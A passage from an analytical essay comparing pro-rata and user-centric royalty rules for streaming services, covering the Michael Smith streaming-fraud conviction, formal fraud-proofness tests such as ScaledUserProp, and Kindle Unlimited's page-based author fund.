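Under the user-centric rule, each play is worth the subscriber's payment divided by the number of songs they played. An artist gains from the switch if its plays are worth more on average than the average revenue per play across the whole service. In the example with three subscribers, the service's average is 30 cents per play, so X loses with plays worth 12.5 cents each, while Y and Z gain with plays worth $1 each.

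An artist's size and genre matter here only when they correlate with having light or heavy listeners. Under user-centric payment, a star with millions of occasional listeners can gain, and an obscure band whose few fans play music all day can lose. Muikku likewise found that widely popular artists with a broad audience earned almost the same under both rules, and suggested that the popular artists who lost most had fewer listeners who played them repeatedly.

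Age helps to explain the losses in hip-hop. *A Meta Study of User-Centric Distribution for Music Streaming* (Pedersen, 2020) cites a study in which people aged 18 to 25 were 19% of users but generated 24% of royalties. If everyone paid the same fee, these listeners would direct only 19% of royalties under a user-centric rule, and student discounts would reduce that share further. Artists with young audiences would therefore lose income even if they were not stars.

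Song length was also a factor in the German survey. Pro-rata pays per play, so an hour of short songs earns more than an hour of long ones. Metal tracks in the survey's song data were 17% longer than average, so someone who listened only to metal would generate fewer plays per hour. A user-centric rule would give that person's whole fee to metal bands, regardless of song length.

According to Houghton's *Study shows who wins and loses if music streamers adopt user-centric payments*, Pro Musik named three characteristics of artists who gain. They have many listeners relative to their streams, they receive a large share of each listener's time, and their listeners spend more on the service. These are the three parts of the user-centric formula. An artist's income is the number of listeners multiplied by the average amount each passes on, which is the listener's spending multiplied by the artist's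 share of their time.

Differences between audiences can also explain why earlier studies point in opposite directions. Pedersen compared four of them and found that the Finnish and French studies suggested gains for creators below the very top, while the older Norwegian and Danish ones suggested gains for some top and mid-level creators. The Norwegian and Danish studies used data from WiMP, a smaller service that later became Tidal. If its heaviest users preferred less popular music, a user-centric rule would have moved money towards the most popular artists. In all four studies, the record labels' share hardly changed, which suggests that money would mostly move between artists at the same company.

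### The most popular artists and those with few listeners

Studies with good records of each user's listening fairly consistently find that the top artists' share would fall under user-centric payment, but the average gain for other artists could be too small to notice. Suppose the ten biggest artists receive 5% of a pool and lose 17.2% of that share, as on Deezer. That would free 0.86% of the pool, enough to raise the average payment to all other artists by about 0.9%. Individual artists' payments would change much more, mostly because money would move among the millions of artists below the top ten.

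User-centric payments become less predictable for an artist with almost no listeners. In Muikku's extreme case, a subscriber plays only one track, once, in a month, and its owners receive the whole €7, compared with a fraction of a cent under pro-rata. If the subscriber also plays 2,000 other tracks, the user-centric payment falls to about a third of a cent. Muikku found that changes of 50% or more in either direction were not rare, though the small sample must have contributed to them.

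Even a large percentage change in a tiny payment is a small amount of money. Tracks below Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams had earned an average of three cents a month, so doubling their pay would bring it to six cents. A user-centric rule can help a musician with a few thousand regular listeners, but it can't provide an income to one with hardly any. A fund for AI training data would have the same limit if it paid contributors only when someone used their work.

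All of these studies hold behaviour fixed by applying two formulas to the same listening records. MIDiA's evaluation of real payments on SoundCloud does the same, because nobody observed what those fans would have played under pro-rata. After a switch, artists might release longer songs, put more effort into their existing fans, or leave for a service that pays them better. The last possibility is central to Alaei and colleagues' theoretical case for pro-rata.

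SoundCloud gives one example of a change in behaviour, citing the economist Will Page, co-author of *'User-centric' revisited*. After the rapper Kelow LaTesha engaged her audience more actively, the share of her royalties that came from her "true fans" rose from 32% to 45.7% in a month. The example covers only one artist and one month, and the share could have risen partly because other listeners listened less.

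### The case for keeping each fee with what its payer used

The simulations can show who would gain from a switch, but they can't show who should gain. Dimont argues that, in fairness, streaming services should reward artists "for generating fans, not streams". An artist who attracts many subscribers to a service may earn little if those subscribers don't listen much. He adds that a minimum royalty rate, the remedy many scholars had proposed, wouldn't solve this problem because artists would still be paid by the stream.

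Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero make the argument more exact by asking which rules remain once a few principles are fixed. They start with the two mild properties described in the first section. Because scores must add up across countries, each subscriber can be scored separately, as if each were a country with one inhabitant. Because scores must also match the ratio between artists' plays, they are proportional to plays within one subscriber's record. The only remaining choice is how much weight to give each subscriber's plays:

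Scoreᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ × tᵢⱼ

As before, tᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber j played artist i. The weight wⱼ can depend on who the subscriber is and on everything they played. Each artist's share of the pool equals its share of the total score.

Each of the two familiar rules rests on a further principle, also given in the first section, that then fixes the weights. If equal plays count equally, every weight is the same, which gives the pro-rata rule. If every subscriber must have the same total influence, a subscriber who plays ten times as much as another must have a tenth of the weight per play. The weight is then 1/Uⱼ, where Uⱼ is the subscriber's total number of plays, which gives the user-centric rule.

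Other weights produce compromises. In one of their examples, all users below a lower threshold of plays have the same influence. Above it, influence grows in proportion to plays up to an upper threshold. This is like Deezer's cap with a floor added for light users. With thresholds of 20 and 60 plays, Ann's 80 plays would count as 60, while Ben's ten and Cam's ten would each count as 20. X would receive $18, Y $10.80 and Z $1.20, each between the pro-rata and user-centric payments.

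The argument for preferring the user-centric rule is that, under pro-rata, a group of artists can sometimes earn more by leaving. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero assume that departing artists would take only the subscribers who listen to nobody else. Y and Z would take Ben and Cam, who pay $20 between them. Y and Z receive only $6 under pro-rata, so they would gain by setting up their own service.

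In economics, the "core" is the set of divisions that give no group a reason to leave. Here it consists of every division in which each subscriber's fee goes only to artists that subscriber played. The user-centric rule always meets this condition, but pro-rata often doesn't. The authors also favour the user-centric rule because it limits how much one account can change an artist's pay, and conclude that there are "powerful arguments" for it.

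However, the core allows many different divisions of the money. In the example, X must receive exactly $10, because Ann plays only X, and Y must receive Ben's $10. But Cam's $10 could all go to Y, all go to Z, or be split equally between them, even though Cam played Y four times as often as Z. The test supports giving Cam's fee only to artists Cam played, but dividing it in proportion to plays requires the other principles as well.

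The test also depends on an assumption about what departing artists could earn. The paper calls its assumption pessimistic, because someone who spends 99% of their listening on the departing artists would probably follow them. Alaei and colleagues find that pro-rata can be the better rule for keeping artists on a service, partly because they assume a departing artist can charge heavy users more than the flat fee.

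Applying the principle also requires a record of what each subscriber used, which streaming services have. For an AI chatbot, someone would have to estimate which works contributed to each subscriber's answers, and an error in that estimate would send the subscriber's money to the wrong people.

### Equal subscribers and unequal plays

Because the user-centric rule treats subscribers equally, it pays different amounts for plays of the same song. Page and Safir objected that listeners may find it inequitable for the same track to earn "significantly different per-stream values". Ben's play of Y earns $1. If Ann played the same song once more, that play would earn about 12 cents, though she may have enjoyed the song just as much. If payment is meant to reflect how much listening an artist provides, there is no obvious reason why a song should earn less because its listener also likes many others.

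Supporters of user-centric payment can answer that plays already have different values. Spotify divides its money separately by country and month, so a stream in a rich country usually earns more than one in a poor country. But those differences reflect how much money subscribers in each country bring in. Ann and Ben pay the same fee in the same country, so under user-centric payment their plays would differ in value only because one of them listens more than the other.

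A subscriber's fee also may not belong entirely to the artists they played. A subscription buys access to a whole catalogue, including songs the subscriber may want next month. Ben might not pay $10 for Y alone, and if so, part of his fee pays for having the choice. That weakens the claim that Y has earned the whole fee, but it doesn't justify giving the money to X in particular, because X's 80 plays don't measure how much Ben values being able to hear X.

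The formal results can't settle this disagreement, because each rule follows from a principle that many people would accept on its own. I still think there are reasons to prefer one over the other in some cases. The user-centric principle is stronger when subscribers care where their money goes, and the pro-rata principle is stronger when they mainly want the largest catalogue for a flat fee.

Changing the payment rule needs the agreement of companies that may lose money from it. Dimont suggests that the change could come from the industry, from litigation, or from the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some music royalty rates in the United States. He expects the major labels and the streaming services to resist. Pedersen adds that a user-centric system costs more to run, which would leave less to distribute. Pedersen also says the industry would need to reach a consensus, because a service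 has to apply the rule to a whole subscription tier. SoundCloud avoided the need for consensus by starting with artists who had contracts directly with it, but a service that uses both rules must still decide how to divide each listener's money between the two groups of artists.

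## The Michael Smith fraud and rules that resist fake accounts

Under pro-rata, heavy listeners direct other people's money to the artists they play. Someone can profit from this by opening accounts that play their own songs all day. Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, did so for about seven years. In 2026 he became the first person convicted of streaming fraud in the United States, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026).

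### How the scheme worked

According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith bought email addresses in bulk and paid people in the United States and abroad to register streaming accounts under invented names. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts on services such as Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. He typically bought family plans because they cost less per person. He paid with debit cards issued to fictitious employees so that the accounts would appear to have different owners, and he put $1.3 million of his royalties onto those cards between 2020 and 2023.

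In October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of what he could earn. He had 1,040 accounts running on rented cloud computers, and each could play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 in total. At half a cent per stream, they would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn about $95 in 30 days, many times the price of an ordinary subscription. Deezer's average listener plays 600 tracks a month, fewer than one of Smith's accounts could play in a day.

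Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs to spread the streams across. Services looked for songs with abnormal numbers of plays, and Smith told a conspirator that with too many streams on one song "it comes down". His own catalogue and that of a music publicist he worked with were too small. In 2018 he turned to the chief executive of an AI music company, who agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month in return for 15% of the streaming revenue or $2,000, whichever was greater. Smith gave the songs randomly generated titles, such as "Zygotic Washstands", and credited them to invented performers like "Calm Baseball".

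Ordinary software therefore generated the fake plays, and AI helped Smith hide them. In February 2024, he boasted of more than 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream. Over a catalogue of 200,000 songs, 4 billion streams would average 20,000 per song across five years, which is unremarkable for a real song. Near the end of the scheme, the accounts still produced 80.9 million streams in a single month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

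Several companies raised concerns about Smith long before the payments stopped. A distributor warned him about one of his songs in March 2018. That October, after several services had reported abuse, it told him that it planned to remove all his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in 2019. Smith denied the accusations and carried on. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects and distributes some songwriting royalties in the United States, halted its payments to him in spring 2023. His representatives replied that he had written all the music himself.

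### The outcome in court

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024, alleging that he had obtained more than $10 million. In March 2026, he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). The charge carried a maximum of five years, and Smith agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*.

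Prosecutors had asked for a sentence closer to four years. Cooke reports that Smith's lawyers argued against any prison time, partly because they said the scheme hadn't really affected artists or songwriters. Prosecutors and industry groups disputed this. Under pro-rata, fake streams take money from everyone else in the pool, but the loss to any one artist was small. The $10 million was spread over seven years, or about $1.4 million a year. If all of it had come out of a pool the size of Spotify's 2025 payout, an artist earning $100,000 a year would have lost about $13 a year.

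Such small losses give individual artists little reason to investigate. In total, fraud costs the industry about $300 million a year, according to an estimate that Ghosh and colleagues cite.

### What one fake account earns

The example with three subscribers shows why the scheme paid. Suppose the service now keeps 30% of the $30, leaving $21 for creators. Z, who has only two plays, buys a fourth subscription for $10 and uses it to play Z's work 100 times. The service then collects $40 and pays out $28.

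| Creator | Pro-rata before | Pro-rata after | User-centric before | User-centric after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $16.80 | $11.20 | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Y | $3.78 | $2.52 | $12.60 | $12.60 |
| Z | $0.42 | $14.28 | $1.40 | $8.40 |

Under pro-rata, Z's pay rises by $13.86, for a profit of $3.86. Of that increase, $7 is what remains of Z's own fee after the service's cut, and the other $6.86 comes from X and Y. Under user-centric payment, Z gets back only the $7 and loses $3, while X and Y lose nothing.

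A second identical account would lose money even under pro-rata. It would cost $10 and raise Z's income by only $9.29, because Z already has more than half the plays and the new ones would mostly dilute Z's own. On a large service, one person can add thousands of accounts before the next one becomes unprofitable.

Z could also use a real subscriber. If Z refunds Ben's $10 fee and Ben plays Z 100 times instead of playing Y, Z's pay under pro-rata rises by $10.85. Fans sometimes do this without being paid. The band Vulfpeck released an album of silent tracks and asked fans to stream it while they slept, which Yu gives as another example of manipulation under pro-rata.

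The opportunity for fraud, like the cross-subsidy, comes from the flat fee. If a service charged 10 cents per play and paid out 7 cents, anyone playing their own song would lose 3 cents each time under either rule. If a company sold a chatbot for a flat monthly fee and divided its revenue by use, a contributor could buy accounts and ask questions that drew on their own work.

### Three tests for manipulation

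Ghosh and colleagues turn these schemes into formal tests. They consider only rules that treat all subscribers alike and all creators alike, because a service that could reliably recognise fake accounts would delete them.

A rule is fraud-proof if adding fake subscribers never raises the combined pay of any group of creators by more than the fees those subscribers pay. In symbols, for k fake subscribers who each pay a fee f:

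Pay of the group after − pay of the group before ≤ k × f

Checking the rule with one fake subscriber at a time is enough. If no account can earn back more than its fee, whatever accounts already exist, then a thousand accounts can't earn back more than a thousand fees.

Bribery-proofness applies the same limit to real subscribers. If k of them change what they play, no group of creators may gain more than k fees in total. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero had proposed a weaker version that limits how much one artist can gain when one user changes their plays. Applying the limit to groups prevents someone who controls a hundred artist names from exceeding it by making a small gain on each.

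When a service pays out everything it collects, any fraud-proof rule is also bribery-proof. If the service keeps a cut, however, some rules stop fake accounts but not bribes.

A rule resists identity splitting if a group of creators can't change its total pay by splitting or merging names while each subscriber plays the group as much as before. A stronger version of this test also lets plays move from one subscriber to another, as long as the total number of plays stays the same. Pro-rata is the only rule that treats creators alike and passes the stronger test, because it ignores who did the listening. This also makes it easy to exploit with fake listeners.

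### Which rules pass

The comparison includes a rule that divides each subscriber's money equally among the creators they played, however often they played each one. It also includes ScaledUserProp, a new rule the researchers designed.

| Test | Pro-rata | User-centric | Equal split of each fee | ScaledUserProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake subscribers | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bribed subscribers | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
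| Identity splitting | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Identity splitting, stronger version | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Gaining plays never lowers pay | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Spreading plays more evenly over listeners never lowers pay | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |

User-centric payment passes the first two tests because a new account can't change where anyone else's fee goes and can return at most its own fee minus the service's cut. The same argument applies to bribes and to the equal split of each fee.

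The equal split fails when creators can use more than one name. Cam plays Y eight times and Z twice, so each receives $3.50 of the $7 left from Cam's fee. If Z had released the two songs under different names, the $7 would be split three ways and Z would collect $4.67.

The last test in the table is about fairness, not fraud. Suppose one fan plays a band six times and other artists four times, while a second listener plays the band twice and others 98 times. If each listener pays $7, the band earns $4.34 under the user-centric rule. If they had each played the band four times, with their other plays unchanged, its plays would be spread more evenly, but it would earn only $3.77 because each of the second listener's plays is worth so little.

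### Searching for suspicious artists

A service could keep pro-rata and try to find the people who abuse it. Ghosh and colleagues look for suspicious artists rather than suspicious listeners, because some people legitimately play music for most of their waking hours. For a given group of artists, they calculate how much the group's pay would fall if certain subscribers had never joined, then subtract those subscribers' fees. The group's "potentially suspicious profit" is the largest result for any choice of subscribers.

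After the fraud in the example, Z's suspicious profit is the $3.86 that the fake account earned. But an honest artist can have a suspicious profit too. X's was $6.80 before the fraud, because Ann paid $10 and brought X $16.80. Investigators can use the measure to choose which artists to examine, but they can't use it to distinguish a devoted fan from a bot.

The search also needs a limit on how many artists to consider together. Checking them one at a time would miss someone like Smith, who spread his plays over many invented performers. With no limit on group size, the search would flag many honest artists with devoted fans. The researchers therefore look for the most suspicious group of at most k artists. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method always finds the answer in a reasonable time on large datasets.

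Artists who look innocent individually can look suspicious as a group. Ten artists may each receive a small share of the plays from the same fake accounts, so ranking artists individually can miss them. Checking every possible group quickly becomes impossible, because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten artists from a thousand, and each group also requires deciding which subscribers to remove.

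The proof rules out a fast, exact method that works in every case, unless NP-hard problems are easier than most computer scientists believe. Services may still be able to catch fraudsters in practice, because real fraud may be much easier to spot than the hardest cases, and because services have payment details and network addresses, which the mathematical problem leaves out. Smith ran all his accounts from his home, although he disguised this. Under user-centric payment, services would have no fraud of this kind to search for, because no group of subscribers can bring an artist more than the group paid.

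### The cost of being fraud-proof

An unavoidable disadvantage of fraud-proof rules is that some artists may earn far more per play than others. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a rule can be neither fraud-proof nor bribery-proof if it keeps the ratio of the highest to the lowest artist's pay per play below a fixed limit, whatever people listen to.

Suppose a service promises that no artist will earn more than ten times as much per play as another. A newcomer with no listeners joins the three creators in the example, buys one $10 account, and plays their own music 1,000 times. The other creators have 100 plays between them. Even if each of those plays earns ten times as much as a fake one, all 100 together earn only as much as the 1,000 fake plays. The newcomer therefore receives at least $14, half of the $28 payout, and profits by at least $4.

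A looser limit just means the fraudster needs more fake plays. If the ratio could reach 100, 10,000 fake plays would have the same effect. Only a rule that lets the value of each play fall without limit as a user plays more can prevent this. User-centric payment does so by dividing one fee among all the plays a subscriber makes. Page and Safir's complaint that the same track earns different amounts from different listeners therefore applies, to some degree, to every fraud-proof rule.

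### The ScaledUserProp rule

ScaledUserProp tries to reduce these differences without making fraud profitable. It does so by taking the service's cut unevenly. The service keeps more of a light user's fee and less, or none, of a heavy user's. Each subscriber j then contributes to the artists they played according to this formula:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ min(g × Uⱼ, f) × tᵢⱼ / Uⱼ

As before, tᵢⱼ is the number of times subscriber j played creator i, and Uⱼ is that subscriber's total number of plays. The fee is f, and g is an amount per play. A subscriber's contribution rises by g with each play until it reaches the whole fee. The service sets g so that the contributions add up to the amount it has promised to pay out.

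In the example, the payout is $21. Ann plays so much that her contribution reaches the full $10. The remaining $11 must come from Ben and Cam, who have 20 plays between them, so g is 55 cents and each contributes $5.50. Ann's $10 goes to X and Ben's $5.50 goes to Y. Of Cam's $5.50, $4.40 goes to Y and $1.10 to Z. The payments are $10 for X, $9.90 for Y and $1.10 for Z, all between the pro-rata and user-centric amounts.

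Ben's and Cam's plays are now worth 4.4 times as much as Ann's, compared with eight times under user-centric payment. The service still keeps $9, but it takes $4.50 each from Ben and Cam and nothing from Ann. Light users who dislike subsidising other people's favourite artists might object to this too.

The rule works like Deezer's cap, but with a limit that changes from month to month. In the example, a subscriber's plays stop adding to their influence at about 18, when 55 cents per play uses up the $10 fee. With a 30% cut, no one reaches the limit if every subscriber listens less than about 1.43 times the average, and the rule is then identical to pro-rata. If the service kept nothing, the rule would be identical to user-centric payment.

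Z's fake account no longer makes a profit, but it loses only $0.30. After Z buys the $10 subscription, the payout is $28, with $10 each from Ann and the fake account and $4 each from Ben and Cam. Z receives $10.80 in total, which is $9.70 more than before.

The fake account can still hurt other artists. It lowers Y's pay from $9.90 to $7.20, so Z could spend a net 30 cents to reduce a rival's pay by $2.70. Under user-centric payment, the same account would cost Z $3 and leave Y's pay unchanged. The proof also assumes that every account pays the same fee. Smith bought family plans, so a real service would have to limit each account's contribution to what that account paid.

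Ghosh and colleagues tested the rules on the Music Listening Histories Dataset, which contains 27 billion plays by about 583,000 users of 439,000 artists. They compared the pay per play of the 100 best-paid and 100 worst-paid artists with what pro-rata would have paid. Among the three fraud-proof rules, ScaledUserProp came closest to equal pay per play, especially when the service kept a substantial cut, and the equal split of each fee did worst. ScaledUserProp reduced the highest rates considerably even when the service paid out more than 90% of its revenue, but it raised the lowest rates only gradually.

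The artists paid most per play tended to have infrequent listeners, and those paid least had devoted fans who played a lot of music. The gaps were much smaller in a second test, which assigned artists at random to 10,000 simulated users, so no artist attracted mainly heavy or light users. Neither test included fraud, and both measured fairness by equal pay per play, which favours rules close to pro-rata. Someone who thinks each subscriber's fee should go to the artists that subscriber chose would judge the results differently.

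### When detection is enough

The tests above allow a fake account to play any number of songs. Yu argues that this makes pro-rata look worse than it is, because services can remove the most obvious fake plays. In his model, each artist chooses how many fake accounts to buy, and every account can make only a limited number of plays without being caught. Under pro-rata, all artists do best by staying honest, whatever the others do, as long as:

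L ≤ A × (1 + q / (1 − d))

Here L is the number of plays a fake account can make unnoticed in a month, A is the average for real subscribers, and d is the smallest artist's share of real plays. The extra cost of fraud is q = (c − b) / b, where c is the cost of a fake account as a multiple of the subscription fee and b is the fraction of revenue the service pays artists.

On a large service with many tiny artists, d is almost zero and the formula reduces to A × c / b. Each play earns an artist b / A of one fee, so an account recovers its cost after A × c / b plays. If the average subscriber plays 600 tracks a month, the service pays out 70%, and a fake account costs 20% more than the fee because of the work involved, the threshold is 600 × 1.2 / 0.7, or about 1,030 plays a month. Smith's estimate of 636 plays a day per account comes to 19,080 a month, more than 18 times the threshold.

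By the same rough calculation, Deezer's cap of 1,000 plays per user would make these fake accounts unprofitable, because it is just below the 1,030 plays they need to break even. But if running an account cost nothing beyond the fee, it would break even at 857 plays, and a fake account at the cap could still make money.

Discounts are a bigger problem. If a family plan halved the cost of an account and its plays went into the same pool, a fake account would break even at about 430 plays, fewer than the average subscriber makes. No service could detect such an account from its number of plays alone. Yu excludes this case by assuming that a fake account costs more than the full fee.

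The threshold implies that a service can deter fraud in two ways besides improving detection. It can pay artists a smaller fraction of its revenue, which lowers the return on a fake play but hurts every honest artist and may drive some away. Or it can make fake accounts more expensive, for example by checking identities.

### How far fraud can spread

If fake accounts can play more than the threshold, some artists will cheat. Yu finds that the cheaters are always those with the fewest real plays. Each fake play makes every other play worth less, so popular artists who cheated would mostly devalue their own real plays. Smith's AI-made songs fit this prediction, since they had hardly any real listeners. In the model, all cheaters end up with the same total of real and fake plays, and artists whose real plays already exceed that total stay honest.

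Fraud also has a limit in the model. As fake plays accumulate, each one earns less, until another fake account would cost more than it brings in. Yu proves that total plays can't exceed V times the real ones, where V = (L − A) / (q × A). Yu calls this result reassuring, but the limit can be very high. The table uses the same assumptions as above, with 600 plays for the average subscriber, a 70% payout and a fake account that costs 1.2 times the fee.

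| Plays a fake account can make unnoticed each month | Upper limit on fake plays as a share of all plays | Largest pro-rata weight that prevents fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 52% | 48% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 18% |
| 19,080 | 98% | 2% |

With accounts as active as Smith's, the limit would allow 98% of all plays to be fake, and even at 1,500 plays, slightly more than half. Real services presumably avoid this because most musicians won't commit fraud and detection keeps improving, not because dilution makes fake plays worthless.

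Yu's model limits plays per account, but Smith's emails indicate that the services in the indictment also watched individual songs. Smith got around that by buying more songs, so cheap AI music let him make more plays unnoticed with the same accounts.

Yu argues that fraud can make payments fairer, in the sense that the lowest-paid artist earns more. Fake plays move money from popular artists to those with almost no listeners. In the model, this always happens when new artists can enter freely and fraud is profitable. But only the artists who cheat benefit, and the model assumes that every obscure artist will cheat when it is profitable. An honest musician with few listeners would lose money, as popular artists do.

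### Mixing the rules

A service that can't detect enough fake plays could use the weighted average of pro-rata and user-centric payment from the first section. In the example with a 30% cut, equal weights would raise Z's pay by $10.43 after one fake account, leaving a profit of 43 cents. If pro-rata had a weight of 40%, Z's pay would rise by $9.74 and Z would lose money.

Yu shows that the threshold for a mixed rule is A × (1 + q / (w × (1 − d))). The threshold rises as w falls, so the service can tolerate more active fake accounts. The last column of the table gives the largest w that still deters everyone. If fake accounts can make 1,500 plays unnoticed, a roughly equal mix is enough to deter fraud. The rule would have to be 98% user-centric to deter accounts like Smith's.

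A mixed rule therefore works best alongside reasonably good detection, and it would keep some of the advantages that Alaei and colleagues claim for pro-rata. Unlike ScaledUserProp, it isn't safe against every possible account. The service has to estimate how many fake plays it misses, which is hard, and lower w whenever fraudsters improve.

### Why a minimum can backfire

Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams per track may not discourage people who create huge numbers of songs and play each only a few times. Yu adds such a minimum to the model, treating each track as a separate artist. If cheaters would give each track 1,200 plays anyway, the minimum changes nothing because they already qualify. If they would otherwise stop at 900, it gives them a reason to buy another 100 plays for each track.

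Everyone is then worse off, because the extra fake plays reduce the value of honest artists' plays, and the cheaters spend more while diluting one another's income. This result applies only to minimums slightly above the level that cheaters would have reached anyway. A much higher minimum might stop them, but it would also exclude many real musicians, and Yu doesn't work out which minimum would best balance the two effects.

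At 80.9 million streams a month, Smith could have given 970,000 tracks the minimum 1,000 plays each in a year, if all the streams had been on one service. Yu's model leaves out Spotify's requirement for a minimum number of different listeners. That requirement could raise the cost of fraud for someone with a handful of accounts, but Smith had thousands.

### Stolen accounts, free accounts and real listeners

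Both papers assume that a fraudster pays for the accounts. Someone who hijacks a real subscriber's account pays no fee, so limiting the gain to one fee no longer makes fraud unprofitable. Suppose Z takes over Cam's account and adds 90 plays of Z's songs. Under pro-rata, with the 30% cut, Z's pay rises from $0.42 to $10.17. Under user-centric payment, it rises less, from $1.40 to $6.44. In both cases, the whole increase is profit except for what Z spent to get the password.

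Free accounts, which Ghosh and colleagues leave to later work, create a similar problem. If a bot on a free account brings in $1 from advertisers and the service passes on 70 cents, a fraudster under user-centric payment can collect the 70 cents without paying for a subscription. The advertisers have then paid for ads nobody saw. SoundCloud's user-centric formula includes free listeners, so its protection against fake free accounts depends on detection and on the cost of running bots.

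Ghosh and colleagues also set aside AI-made songs that attract real listeners. If someone uploads huge numbers of these songs and each gets a few plays, every rule in the comparison would pay for them, because the listeners are real. A service that doesn't want to pay for those plays has to decide which songs are eligible before it divides the money.

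## Kindle Unlimited and the choice of what to count

Music services can count plays because most songs last a few minutes. Books vary far more, from a story that takes ten minutes to a novel that takes a month, so a subscription library has to decide what counts as a use. Amazon's library, Kindle Unlimited, opened in July 2014 and relies heavily on self-published authors. It first paid them for each book borrowed, then for each page read. In October 2026, Amazon renamed the service Kindle+ and began paying for audiobook listening too, according to *Kindle+ for Authors* (Caron, 2026). US subscribers pay $11.99 a month.

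### How the monthly fund works

The fund began before Kindle Unlimited, in December 2011, when Amazon offered $500,000 for that month to authors who joined its lending library and sold their e-books only through the Kindle store for at least 90 days (Weinman, 2011, *KDP Select, The $6 Million Fund For Kindle Direct Authors, Is Live*). The monthly amount was $2.5 million when Kindle Unlimited opened and $58.1 million in June 2025, according to Written Word Media's running list, *KDP Global Fund Payouts*.

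Amazon does not promise authors a fixed share of its subscription revenue. It reviews the fund each month to make it "compelling for authors to enroll their books", according to its *Royalties in Kindle+*. In April 2016, Amazon added $2.9 million to a fund it had set at $12 million, according to *Kindle Unlimited KENP rate for April holds steady trend at $0.0048*.

Amazon divides the fund pro-rata by pages read, so the rate per page is the fund divided by the total pages subscribers read. Since November 2015 the rate has differed by country, as Cader (2015) reported in *Trick Rather Than Treat?*.

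When Amazon announced page payments in 2015, it gave an example with a $10 million fund and 100 million pages, or 10 cents a page. In the example, reproduced by the blog Writers and Authors, subscribers borrow a 200-page book 100 times and read half of it on average, which earns the author $1,000. The actual US rate in the first month was 0.58 cents a page, so the author would have earned about $58.

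When the fund is fixed, one author's gain lowers the rate for everyone else. If an author with 1% of all pages read doubles her readership, total reading rises by 1% and every other author's pay falls by about 1%. Over time, Amazon can offset this by adding money. The fund nearly quadrupled from January 2016 to June 2025, while the US rates reported by Written Word Media mostly stayed between 0.40 and 0.54 cents a page. Amazon may have been adding just enough to keep authors enrolled, or revenue and reading may have grown together.

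### Payment per borrowed book

Until July 2015, Amazon paid the same amount for every "qualified borrow", in which the reader got past the first 10% of the book. A 20-page story reached that point after two pages and earned as much as a 500-page novel. Authors could earn more by writing very short books or by publishing a novel in instalments. Those who kept writing long novels earned less per hour of reading.

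Amazon changed the unit after authors asked it to "better align payout with the length of books", according to the announcement published by BroadwayWorld. The table shows how much the change matters in the three-subscriber example, assuming that the 100 uses are pages and that each subscriber borrowed one book from each creator they read.

| Creator | Pro-rata, by borrow | Pro-rata, by page | User-centric, by borrow | User-centric, by page |
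|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $7.50 | $24.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Y | $15.00 | $5.40 | $15.00 | $18.00 |
| Z | $7.50 | $0.60 | $5.00 | $2.00 |

Under pro-rata, changing the unit from borrows to pages cuts Z's pay by more than 90%. If Z had split its two pages into two one-page books and Cam had borrowed both, Z would have received $12 under payment by borrow, but splitting would have earned it nothing extra under payment by page.

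### Payment per page read

Paying by page required a standard page, since readers can choose their own font size. Amazon therefore calculates a Kindle Edition Normalized Page Count from each book's file using standard settings. Amazon pays only for the first time a subscriber reads a page, so a fan or a bot can't earn an author more by rereading a book.

At first, a book's standard page count depended partly on its formatting. Vellum, which makes book-formatting software, reported in *Even More Details about KENPC* that changes in styling could raise or lower the count. It considered offering larger fonts and extra spacing but decided against it, partly because inflated counts would hurt every other author in the fund. An author writing in Alessandra Torre Ink's *How many KU pages are in your book?* recalls that spacing, fonts and page breaks used to inflate the count, but considered it fairly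 accurate by 2019.

Some publishers instead attached whole older books to the end of a new one, a practice known as book stuffing. Amazon's early system measured how much someone had read largely by the furthest point they reached, so a link at the front that took readers to the last page could add hundreds of unread pages to the count.

Amazon responded by revising the count and limiting what one book could earn. A recount took effect in February 2016. Amazon expected it to change the average book's length by less than 5%, but some fiction authors lost 10% or more of their pages, according to *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount*. Those authors lost income even though their books had not changed. A third version followed in August 2017, according to BookBeam's *Amazon Has Just Released KENPC v3.0*. The news site Good e-Reader reported that this version paid authors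 for at most 3,000 pages per title per customer. Just Publishing Advice's *Minimum And Maximum KDP Word Count, File Sizes, And Pages* connects the cap to Kindle Unlimited scams.

The 3,000-page cap is high enough that a paid bot account could still make a profit from a single stuffed book, and then open another. Caron estimates that a full read of an 80,000-word novel, about 380 pages, earns $1.56 at recent rates. At that rate, 3,000 pages would earn about $12.30, slightly more than a month's subscription costs.

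Amazon also forbids authors to reward subscribers for reading, whether with money, contest entries or bonus content. This rule targets what Ghosh and colleagues call bribed users. To enforce its rules, Amazon has closed accounts and taken some publishers to arbitration. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes authors whose accounts were closed by mistake. They lose every book they have on sale and have their unpaid royalties suspended or forfeited, often after an email too vague to explain why. Exclusivity makes a mistaken closure worse, because an author enrolled in the fund can't already be selling the same e-book elsewhere.

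### Bonuses for the most-read authors

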